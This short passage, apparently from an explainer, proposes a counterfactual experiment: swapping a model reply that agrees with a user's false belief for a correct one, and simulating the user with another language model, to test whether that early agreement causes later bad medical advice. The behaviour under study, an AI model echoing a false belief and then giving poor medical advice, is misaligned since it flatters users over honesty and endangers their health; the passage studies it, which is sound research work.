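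Researchers could adapt the earlier driving tests to look for this. They would first count how often bad medical advice follows a reply that agrees with a false belief. They would then replace that reply with a correct one, leave the rest of the conversation unchanged and let the same model continue. If the bad advice disappears, the first mistake caused it. If it stays just as bad, the model probably has a more general problem with medical questions.

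The user's later messages may also need to change, because someone who has just heard a correction would probably reply differently. The researchers could have another language model play the user in both versions and repeat each conversation many times. They would then measure the full effect of the first mistake, including its effect on what the user says next.
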